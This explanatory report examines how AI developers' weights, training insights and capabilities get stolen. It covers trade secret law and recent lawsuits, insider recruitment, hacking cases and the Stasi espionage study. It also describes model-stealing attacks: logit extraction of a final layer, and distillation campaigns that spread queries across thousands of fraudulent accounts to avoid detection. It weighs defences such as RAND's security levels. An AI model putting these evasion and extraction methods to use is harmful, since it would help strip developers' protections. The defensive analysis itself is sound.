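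heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* says that Huawei, a Chinese technology company, has tried to recruit ASML engineers on a large scale since at least 2020, and that the team reportedly works under false names. It also cites a source who believes the prototype EUV system would have been impossible without these engineers' knowledge. If so, the case supports the idea that tacit knowledge moves with people. It also shows that complicated technology moves slowly even then, since Reuters still described the prototype as years from production in July 2026.

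Journalists revealed this case, but their account does not establish that anyone stole trade secrets. The engineers may have remembered protected details, used general skills, or learned what they needed from machines and parts. An outsider can't tell which, and a court would also find it hard.

### What a company has to prove

The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), lets a company sue in federal court. The criminal law under which prosecutors charged Ding uses the same definition of a trade secret.

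A company must first show that its information is a trade secret. Under the act, information doesn't qualify if others could readily find it out by proper means, even if it is valuable and the company took reasonable measures to protect it. The company must then prove misappropriation. A defendant misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using it without consent, in breach of a duty to keep it secret, is also misappropriation.

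Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. A court can order the defendant to stop and award the company its losses and the defendant's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition.

Security measures can be "reasonable" even if they fail. The Ding indictment devotes two pages to Google's precautions because prosecutors had to prove that Google had taken such measures. Google had guards, cameras and badge-controlled floors. It checked devices before they joined the network, logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to staff who needed them, and required every employee to sign a confidentiality agreement. Ding got past all of this, and the jury still found that the files were trade secrets.

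Courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont after photographers took aerial pictures of its unfinished chemical plant. The court refused to require a temporary roof over the site. But careless owners can lose protection. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that owners lose their right to a trade secret if they disclose it to people with no duty to keep it confidential.

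Compartmentalizing information and storing it offline help a company legally as well as technically, because they are evidence that it treated the information as secret. If a developer let every programmer read the details of every project, confidentiality agreements would probably still save its trade secret claim, but a defendant would question how secret the material was.

The act also protects whistleblowers. An employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An employer that leaves notice of this protection out of an employee's confidentiality agreement can't collect the extra damages or its legal fees from that employee. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the public, and it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

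### Memory and the right to change jobs

Several American courts have held that a secret doesn't lose its protection because somebody memorised it. Otherwise, employees could get around the law by memorising a secret instead of copying it. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington state ruled against insurance agents who had memorised some of the client information they took, and the Supreme Court of Ohio reached a similar result in 2008. Both cases concerned client lists, which are much easier to recognise as someone's property than an intuition for how to train a model.

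The DTSA covers intangible information "whether or how stored", which seems to include memory. But the definition also refers to information recorded physically, electronically, photographically or in writing, so a defendant could argue that it excludes knowledge nobody ever recorded.

Courts also let employees keep their general skill and experience, but in AI research these are hard to separate from trade secrets. A list of exact settings for a particular model is probably a secret, while the habit of checking the data when a training run becomes unstable is probably skill. Knowing that a promising method fails beyond a certain size falls somewhere in between. An engineer who knows this can hardly avoid using it, because using it may only mean not trying the method again.

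Some employers have asked courts to stop an employee from joining a competitor, arguing that the employee would inevitably use what they knew. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager from starting work at a competitor for several months. A California court rejected this argument in 2002. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a court may not forbid someone to take a job, and any conditions it sets must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows".

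Employers in California also cannot rely on non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival after leaving. State law has made such agreements void since 1872, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. A law in force since 2024 extends this to agreements signed in other states. Confidentiality agreements remain valid, but a court may refuse to enforce one so broad that it would keep someone from working in their profession.

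Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) quotes Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, who credits these rules, which let ideas spread as people change jobs, with part of Silicon Valley's rise. An AI developer based there may want to keep its methods secret, but the law favours workers' freedom to change employers, and the developer has benefited from that law whenever it hired from a competitor.

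### The cases against OpenAI

A series of departures to a competitor does little to prove misconduct by the competitor. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

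xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence. Lin refused, because the company should have investigated the facts before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. This is an awkward rule for the victim of a well-hidden theft, whose best evidence may be on the defendant's computers. It also protects engineers from lawsuits whose main purpose is to make them regret leaving.

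Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint in June and did not allow another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets. xAI had not linked anything its former staff might have taken to anything OpenAI had done. The ruling leaves open whether anyone took anything. xAI has brought a separate case against Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. A lawyer quoted by Beck Reed Riden said that the FBI was also investigating Li, and that a criminal conviction would have shifted the argument to what OpenAI knew and when.

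Apple's complaint against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, seems designed to supply that link. It also names OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. Apple alleges a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). The companies are still partners, since Apple's products include ChatGPT.

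Gurman (2026) reports in *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft* that Apple says OpenAI encouraged its employees to share components, drawings and other material on unreleased products. According to Fortune, the two former employees are also accused of taking technical specifications and details of Apple's suppliers. Asking for a physical part or a drawing goes well beyond asking about past work. If Apple can prove that OpenAI made such requests, it will have the kind of evidence that xAI lacked.

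Lemley similarly said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if those employees took confidential documents and it is using them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses that the allegations are unproven, and three months after the filing they have not gone to trial. They also concern consumer devices rather than AI models. A stolen AI technique may be harder to identify in court than a stolen drawing because there may be no document to find.

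### Secrets that nobody wrote down

Suppose an engineer learns to prevent a kind of failure in large training runs, never writes the method down, and leaves. A year later, a rival's runs stop failing in that way. To win in court, the old employer would have to describe the method precisely, prove that it knew the method before the engineer left, and show that the rival got it from the engineer rather than by experiment. But the employer has no file to compare and no log of a transfer, and the rival's engineers can truthfully say that they tested many things and kept what worked.

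Keeping a secret in a few people's heads makes it harder to steal from a server but also harder to defend in court. One compromise is to write a dated description of each important secret, encrypt it and store it offline with a short record of who learned the secret and when. This archive would be a new target, but it would be offline and staff would open it only for a lawsuit.

A lawsuit also carries some risk of disclosure, because the company has to explain its secret to a judge, expert witnesses and the other side's lawyers. Courts can seal documents and keep them from the rival's engineers. Even so, a company may decide that a technique with six months of value left isn't worth several years of litigation.

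### Defendants in another country

The Pangang case shows how much a prosecution depends on where the defendant is. Liew lived in California, and a court there sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The state-owned companies that allegedly paid him spent years disputing whether prosecutors had served them with a valid summons, then claimed immunity as arms of a foreign state. They lost that claim, and their trial began in July 2026, but the Justice Department permanently dropped the case six days later. The department gave no explanation, according to the law firm Sidley, so the dismissal doesn't show whether its evidence was weak.

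A private company faces a similar obstacle when it sues. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment in California against XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees, but XTAL had already filed for bankruptcy. Heise online notes that ASML's confidentiality clauses are difficult to enforce in China. A court can order someone to stop using a secret, but it can do little to enforce the order if that person works under a false name on a project their government wants.

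The United States has begun to use sanctions where its courts can't reach. In February 2026 it applied the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time, against a Russian citizen and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that invested in it; and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The Associated Press reports that China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures.

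Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks, customers and investors, but they can't remove knowledge a competitor has already acquired. The threat of losing that access may deter a start-up fund that wants to do business abroad, but it matters less to a laboratory funded by its own government. Sanctions had little effect on Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct.

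Some people convicted in American courts have also received light punishments. Anthony Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, but a presidential pardon in 2021 spared him from serving it. A former engineer at the chip company Broadcom received eight months for using its secrets at a Chinese start-up, according to the department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Ding's lawyers argued that the lost career and the publicity were deterrent enough. That may be true for an engineer who hopes to stay in Silicon Valley, but less so for one with a well-paid job waiting abroad.

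### Departures, notice periods and travel

Because legal action usually comes late, much depends on what a company does when someone leaves. Offboarding involves closing accounts, collecting devices and reminding people of what they have promised. Even closing accounts, the most basic step, can fail. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports Apple's claim that a rare bug let an engineer who had joined OpenAI reach confidential files on Apple's servers for weeks after his employment ended. A company can catch such errors by trying to log in with closed accounts.

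Companies also search a departing employee's recent activity, but they can miss thefts if they don't look back far enough. Ding made his last upload to the first account in May 2023 and resigned in late December. A review of his final 90 days would have found the December files and missed the 500 others. Searching the whole period of employment takes more work, but a company only has to do it for people who knew its most valuable secrets. Even then, computer records won't show what someone copied into a notebook or said in a conversation.

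A signed statement that someone has deleted everything is weak protection, as Ding's example shows, and is more useful later as evidence that the person lied. An exit interview can do more for honest employees if the company names the specific methods they must not discuss. A general warning about "confidential information" doesn't help an engineer who thinks a technique is common knowledge.

A paid notice period, often called garden leave, keeps a departing employee on the payroll but away from both the old company's work and the new employer's. Its value depends on how long the secret stays useful. Six months of leave covers three quarters of an eight-month technical lead, but it is only a short delay for a skill that stays useful for years. Press reports in 2025 described contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain that kept some departing researchers from joining rivals for up to a year.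 In California an employee can generally just resign, so garden leave works only if the person prefers the pay to the new job.

Travel rules protect devices and accounts better than they protect knowledge. Google automatically limited network access for staff who visited China, Iran and certain other countries, which makes it harder to steal data through a hotel network or a seized laptop. Companies can also lend travellers an empty computer. But the photographs in the Iranian case were allegedly taken of a screen in the United States, the night before the flight. A travel ban would prevent employees from being questioned at a foreign border, but it would burden many innocent people with families abroad and wouldn't stop someone from passing on a secret by telephone from home.

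## Do thieves get more by hacking, by recruiting people or by querying the model?

The best route depends on what the thief wants. Someone who wants the weights has to get the file, by breaking in or from someone who already has a copy. Someone who wants an algorithmic insight will often do better by talking to people who know it. Someone who only wants a model that performs about as well on certain tasks may not need to get inside the company, because they can ask the original model millions of questions and train their own on the answers.

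The table compares the three routes for each asset. "Capability" means what a model can do, as distinct from the file or the methods behind it. The ratings are rough judgements that assume the developer has good commercial security and sells access to its model.

| Asset | Route | What the thief gets | Cost | Risk of detection | Skill needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hacking | The complete model | High | Medium to high, because the file is large | Low to medium: chips, and people to run them |
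| Weights | People | The complete model, if the person can copy the file | Low to medium | Low where customers hold copies, high in a guarded room | Low to medium |
| Weights | Querying | At most a small part | Low | Medium | Very high, since the part doesn't work alone |
| Insights | Hacking | Code, documents and messages | Low to medium | Medium | High |
| Insights | People | Explanations, failed attempts and, if the person changes jobs, skill | Low for a conversation, high for a hire | Low for a conversation, medium for copied files | High, but less if the person comes too |
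| Insights | Querying | Hints that an approach works | Low | Low | Very high |
| Capability | Hacking | Use of the model through stolen accounts until somebody closes them | Low | Medium | Low |
| Capability | People | Use of the model through an employee's or customer's account | Low | Medium | Low |
| Capability | Querying | A rival model that does similarly well on chosen tasks | Low to medium | Low for each account, high for a large campaign | High: a good model of one's own, chips and engineers |

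Querying is cheap at first and demanding afterwards, so it suits rival laboratories much better than criminals.

### People and hackers as sources of insights

The view that people are the main danger to insights comes largely from 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The researchers listed 44 ways to steal insights, asked the experts whether each class of attacker could use each one, and combined the yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale.

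Seven of the 44 methods fall under human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting employees. The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could use some methods, such as finding exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, learning from former employees and tricking staff into giving access. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes.

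A yes-or-no answer about whether an attacker could do something doesn't reveal how often it happens or how much the attacker gets.

Hacking seems at first to be the leading method in known cases. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Among the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the aim, 46 percent involved hacking, which it calls China's preferred method. The spies sought commercial technology in 54 percent of these cases and military technology in 29 percent.

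CSIS gives no separate figure for recruitment. The cases without hacking can't serve as one, because some involve engineers who stole designs for their own companies, with no known recruiter. CSIS's list also leaves out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property. Many of these probably concern former employees, so leaving them out makes hacking look more common than it is.

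A list of reported cases includes only spying that somebody noticed, and it isn't obvious which route this favours. Hacking would account for about 30 percent of all cases if investigators were twice as likely to discover a hack as any other kind of spying, and about 63 percent if they were half as likely. A hack often leaves records that a company can search years later, unlike a conversation at dinner. But prosecutors can more easily charge an employee in California than a hacker in Beijing, and a prosecution makes the case public.

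Recruited insiders can go unnoticed for a long time. Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who stole secrets about the Space Shuttle and the C-17 transport aircraft, had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979, according to CSIS. Prosecutors didn't charge him until 2008.

The number of thefts is also a poor guide to the damage. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls the use of insiders the most damaging method of Chinese economic espionage. This is consistent with the CSIS count if hackers steal more often but insiders take more valuable things.

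### What informants were worth to East Germany

The best measurement of what a state gains by spying through people concerns East Germany. The foreign intelligence service of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of everything its informants abroad delivered, and the records for 1970 to 1989 survived by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses them to estimate how much the stolen information helped East German industry.

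The working version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, describes the design. The database holds 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and a list of keywords. The two economists used the keywords to assign every item to one or more industries. For each industry they then calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, in both East and West Germany. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

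change in productivity gap = b × stolen information received earlier + effect of other factors

The other factors include each side's own research and the initial gap. If b is negative, the East caught up faster (or fell behind more slowly) in industries where it had stolen more.

A negative b could be misleading if the Stasi had placed its informants in industries that were going to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of informants, which reduced the information reaching some industries for reasons unrelated to their progress. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the basic estimate. They also tested whether the stolen information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed economies. It didn't, as one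 would expect if only East Germany had the information.

They concluded that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. This estimate depends on modelling choices. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cited an earlier draft with a figure of 10.3 percent and a return of over 500 to 1 on a programme that cost €11 million.

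That ratio overstates how much spying helped the country as a whole, because industries that received stolen technology tended to do less research of their own. Kristie Macrakis, a historian who worked in the Stasi archives, judged the Stasi's technical espionage a failure for much the same reason. Glitz and Meyersson accept that the spying displaced research but think it did more good than harm overall.

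Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, which is another reason not to judge a route by the number of thefts. In AI, too, one compact insight can matter more than a server full of documents. The gains were also larger in industries already close to the West German level. If AI is similar, laboratories just behind the leaders have the most to gain from stolen insights. The informants were often mid-ranking engineers, not heads of department, so a developer that watches only its star researchers could miss the people a spy would approach.

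The study can't show whether people are better sources than hackers, because it covers no hackers. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, mentions other limits, namely that East Germany had a planned economy, faced a wide trade embargo, and spied with the techniques of its time. The embargo, though, makes the case more relevant to Chinese AI developers, which face American restrictions on advanced chips.

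### Hacking for insights

Hackers can get insights too, because employees write them down. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that someone had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The intruder copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because the intruder hadn't taken customer data and they believed it was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

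If that belief was right, an attacker with far fewer resources than a state obtained some of OpenAI's technical details but did not reach its weights. The case also shows how incomplete the public record can be. The theft became public more than a year later, and only because people inside the company talked to a journalist.

Operation Aurora was a much larger campaign. In January 2010 Google announced that attackers had broken into its networks, and it blamed China. According to CSIS, they had also entered the networks of more than 30 other American companies. At Google they sought technology, activists' email accounts and the system that managed users' passwords. The security company McAfee later reported that the attackers had targeted the systems in which companies store their source code. At an AI developer, such a system would hold the training code, including exact settings that no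 employee could recite.

According to press reports, the attack on Google began when an employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message. CSIS lists the case as a penetration of Google's networks, although it started with deceiving a person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise put this kind of trick under stolen credentials rather than human intelligence. The split between hacking and people therefore depends partly on how one classifies such cases.

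Good spies combine hacking with recruiting people. Hackers took data on Boeing's C-17, the aircraft whose secrets Chung had passed on, with the help of Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman. When Su pleaded guilty in 2016, he admitted telling the hackers which people, companies and technologies to target. A former employee of an AI developer could guide a hacker in the same way without revealing any techniques. Knowing which of a thousand folders holds the current training recipe would save an intruder weeks of searching, during which they could be caught.

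Hacking is probably the better way to get a long recipe with all its settings. Recruiting people is better for getting short findings, the reasons behind a design, and knowledge of what failed, which employees often don't document. An insider can sometimes deliver a long recipe too, as in the case of the Samsung researcher who allegedly copied out 600 manufacturing steps by hand.

### Weights

Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so a person can only help steal weights by copying the file or by letting someone else in. Hackers have copied that much data before. CSIS lists an intrusion in August 2006 in which Chinese hackers downloaded 10 to 20 terabytes from an unclassified US Defense Department network, equivalent to at least ten copies of a 1-terabyte model. The network was connected to the internet, so the case is weak evidence about air-gapped networks, but it shows that size alone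 doesn't protect a file on a connected one.

The two best-known leaks of weights didn't require hacking. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was one of his company's models and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked copy was a compressed version of a model with 70 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap USB drive. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden marker that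 identifies a copy and can help a developer trace a leak, though it doesn't get the model back.

In both cases the developer had given copies to people outside the company. Meta gave Llama to researchers for free, and Mensch described the Mistral model as an old one that the company had distributed "quite openly". These leaks are good evidence that weights leak when many people hold them, which should concern any developer that installs its models on customers' machines. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a closely guarded file is to leak.

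As of October 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of its weights. Such a theft could have stayed secret, though, as the less serious intrusion at OpenAI did for more than a year.

Querying a model can't replace stealing the file, although it has let researchers extract a small part of one. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using detailed information about word probabilities that the service returned with its answers. The final layer turns the model's internal state into scores for possible next words, and its dimensions reveal how wide the model is. The attack did not recover the rest of the model. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make it harder.

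### Copying what a model can do

Distillation doesn't need any of the original's weights. The copier starts with a model of their own, sends the original a large number of questions, and collects the answers. They then train their model to produce those answers. For each token in an answer, the copier's model gives a probability p that this token comes next, and training lowers the average of

loss = −log p

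If the copier's model gives the original's next token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11. After training on enough examples, the copy tends to answer similar questions similarly. A developer that distils its own model can train on the original's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token the original outputs. An outside customer usually gets only the text.

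Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two American senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Anthropic counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in that campaign between April 22 and June 5, and that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The table gives Anthropic's figures.

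| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

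The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each company gained. DeepSeek had the fewest, but according to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Such examples teach a model how to work through a problem, and relatively few can be enough. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. Those scores can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well.

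Spreading questions over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at accounts together and noticing shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of near-identical questions about the same narrow skill.

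On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on such campaigns. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. They think the Chinese government probably knew. They also dispute DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

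The next day, China's commerce ministry called the claims baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry added that American developers have also distilled Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

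Much of this reply is an argument that distillation is legitimate, which doesn't settle whether these companies did it. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying account records, and it has an interest in the outcome. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic's letter asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible and to close loopholes that let Chinese developers use advanced American chips.

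Chinese companies therefore probably queried American models on a large scale. It is far less certain how much this improved their own models. Anthropic says their recent progress depends "in significant part" on American models but gives no measurement. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each of its 150,000 exchanges with Claude had produced 1,000 tokens, the total would have been about 0.001 percent of that. Claude's answers could have mattered only in the later stages of training, where developers use much less data and choose it more carefully.

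### Why isolation and secrecy don't prevent it

Neither an air gap around the master copy of the weights nor an egress limit affects someone who copies the model by querying the public service. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the whole Alibaba campaign would have produced 28.8 billion tokens, or about 115 gigabytes of text. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, as in the earlier example, produces that much in eight hours, so the campaign would have been less than 1 percent of its traffic over the 45 days.

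Employees' silence doesn't prevent copying by query either, because the copier doesn't need information from them. Even if staff keep a training method completely secret, every customer can see its results in the model's answers.

Attackers with far fewer resources than a state could afford to query a model this much. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 28.8 billion tokens would cost about $430,000, less than half the budget that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate. The real cost may be lower because, according to Broadband Breakfast, the agencies say Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear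 to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

A developer could prevent outside distillation completely by serving only a closed group of trusted users, but it would lose its public business. Short of that, it can check customers' identities more strictly and watch for accounts that run around the clock, which are among the advisory's suggestions listed by Help Net Security. It can also show less of a model's reasoning, vary the style of its answers, or quietly switch suspected copiers to a weaker model.

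Quiet switching is risky because most suspects may be innocent. Suppose 25,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 22,500 copiers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. More than four out of five flagged accounts would then belong to honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing it. Researchers who test the model's safety could draw the wrong conclusions, so the agencies recommend telling them when answers change.

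Developers can detect distillation campaigns more reliably if they share information about them, because a copier that spreads its questions over several companies may look harmless to each one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to do so, but Anthropic believes antitrust rules make this harder, according to Music Business Worldwide.

The law offers limited help against distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Fortune* that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and learning from a product's answers looks much like reverse engineering. A developer could argue that using false identities is misrepresentation, which the law counts as improper means, but it would still have to identify the secret the copier took.

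### What distillation fails to copy

Someone who copies a model by querying it doesn't directly get the developer's algorithmic insights, because the answers contain no record of how the developer cleaned its data, kept a long training run stable or reduced its use of computing power. The copier also needs a capable model to start from and has to pay to train it.

Abilities that the questions didn't cover are also hard to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the imitations competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap in accuracy, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. Anyone who judges a copied model after a few conversations, including the copier, can easily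 mistake its convincing tone for knowledge.

Later results are more favourable to copiers. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that its own R1 had worked through. The smaller model solved about 73 percent of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning without R1's examples. But DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, whereas outside copiers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning or none of it. Developers hide the reasoning because it helps copiers, which is presumably also why Moonshot, according to Anthropic, tried to reconstruct Claude's.

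A distilled copy may also lack the original model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. A copy learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and the copier chooses the examples. Anthropic therefore considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report testing whether the accused companies' models lack them, and a copier can add its own.

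Finally, a copy doesn't automatically keep up with the original. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But copiers can do more than imitate answers. Anthropic also describes laboratories using Claude to write tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. If a computer can check the solutions, as it often can in mathematics and programming, the copier's model can keep improving at those tasks even after it overtakes the model that wrote them. Broadband Breakfast reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, concluded that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us", which would be right if they only imitated answers.

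## Would these measures stop a state that made the theft a priority?

Nobody can yet promise that these measures would stop such a state. In 2024 RAND called level 5 for model weights "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. The engineers now drafting a standard for level 5 hope to make it available in 2028 or 2029. Level 4, which is meant to stop state hackers' more routine operations, looks achievable sooner, though it would make daily work much less convenient.

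RAND also defines its highest security level more cautiously than the one below it. A level 4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state groups, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND puts no percentage on either level. Neither definition covers all operations, which matters because a thief needs to take a model only once.

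### What levels 4 and 5 require

The table groups the main measures from RAND's 2024 study of weights and the 2026 study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Measures | Level 4 | Level 5 | Attack they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | Isolated storage for weights; air-gapped production networks for work on insights | No outside connection, except for weights in production use | Hacking over the internet |
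| Shielding and soundproofing | Rooms that block radio signals and sound; noise on windows; screen filters | Highest-tier secure facilities; random noise and delays to hide what the hardware is doing | Bugs, cameras and stray signals |
| Vetting and monitoring | Surveillance for insider risk; reports of personal relationships; integrity tests | Government clearance or an equivalent check | Bribery, extortion, seduction and planted employees |
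| Travel and place of work | Strict rules for foreign travel; remote work only from approved fixed places | Tighter travel limits; no remote work on insights; possibly housing on site | Theft of devices, eavesdropping and approaches to staff away from the office |
| Suppliers | Independent checks of hardware | Very few trusted suppliers; separate purchasing for each compartment | Altered equipment and software |
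| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight | Flaws the defender doesn't know about |

Some of RAND's less obvious measures counter specific tricks. At level 4, employees who handle insights have to take holidays and rotate duties, because a colleague who covers for them may notice something odd. RAND would also have companies vet investors, since a foreign government that owns part of a company can put pressure on its managers. At level 5, companies would provide personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. They would also make the model take the same time over every answer, because small differences in response time could reveal information about what happens inside it.

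The travel and housing rules exist mainly to protect insights such as training techniques. An engineer can memorize a technique and leave with it, so protecting it at level 5 means controlling where the engineer lives, works and travels.

If a state plants an employee, the separately encrypted compartments of level 4 should confine the spy to one area of research, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the spy would still be hard to detect. At level 5 they would use cleared staff, which they consider a more direct but still imperfect defence, and would let nobody work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Separate purchasing would similarly keep a state that has corrupted one supplier from automatically reaching every compartment.

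RAND wants so many layers because the strongest attackers know of software flaws that nobody has reported. If an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 6 percent with four layers and 0.4 percent with eight. But independence is hard to arrange. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the attacker recruits someone who can open every layer, the total chance with eight layers rises to about 5.4 percent, and adding a ninth would hardly reduce it.

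A few attacks are too powerful for any company to stop. Both studies list one of these, a military takeover of the premises, among the ways to steal an AI developer's secrets.

### The standard for level 5

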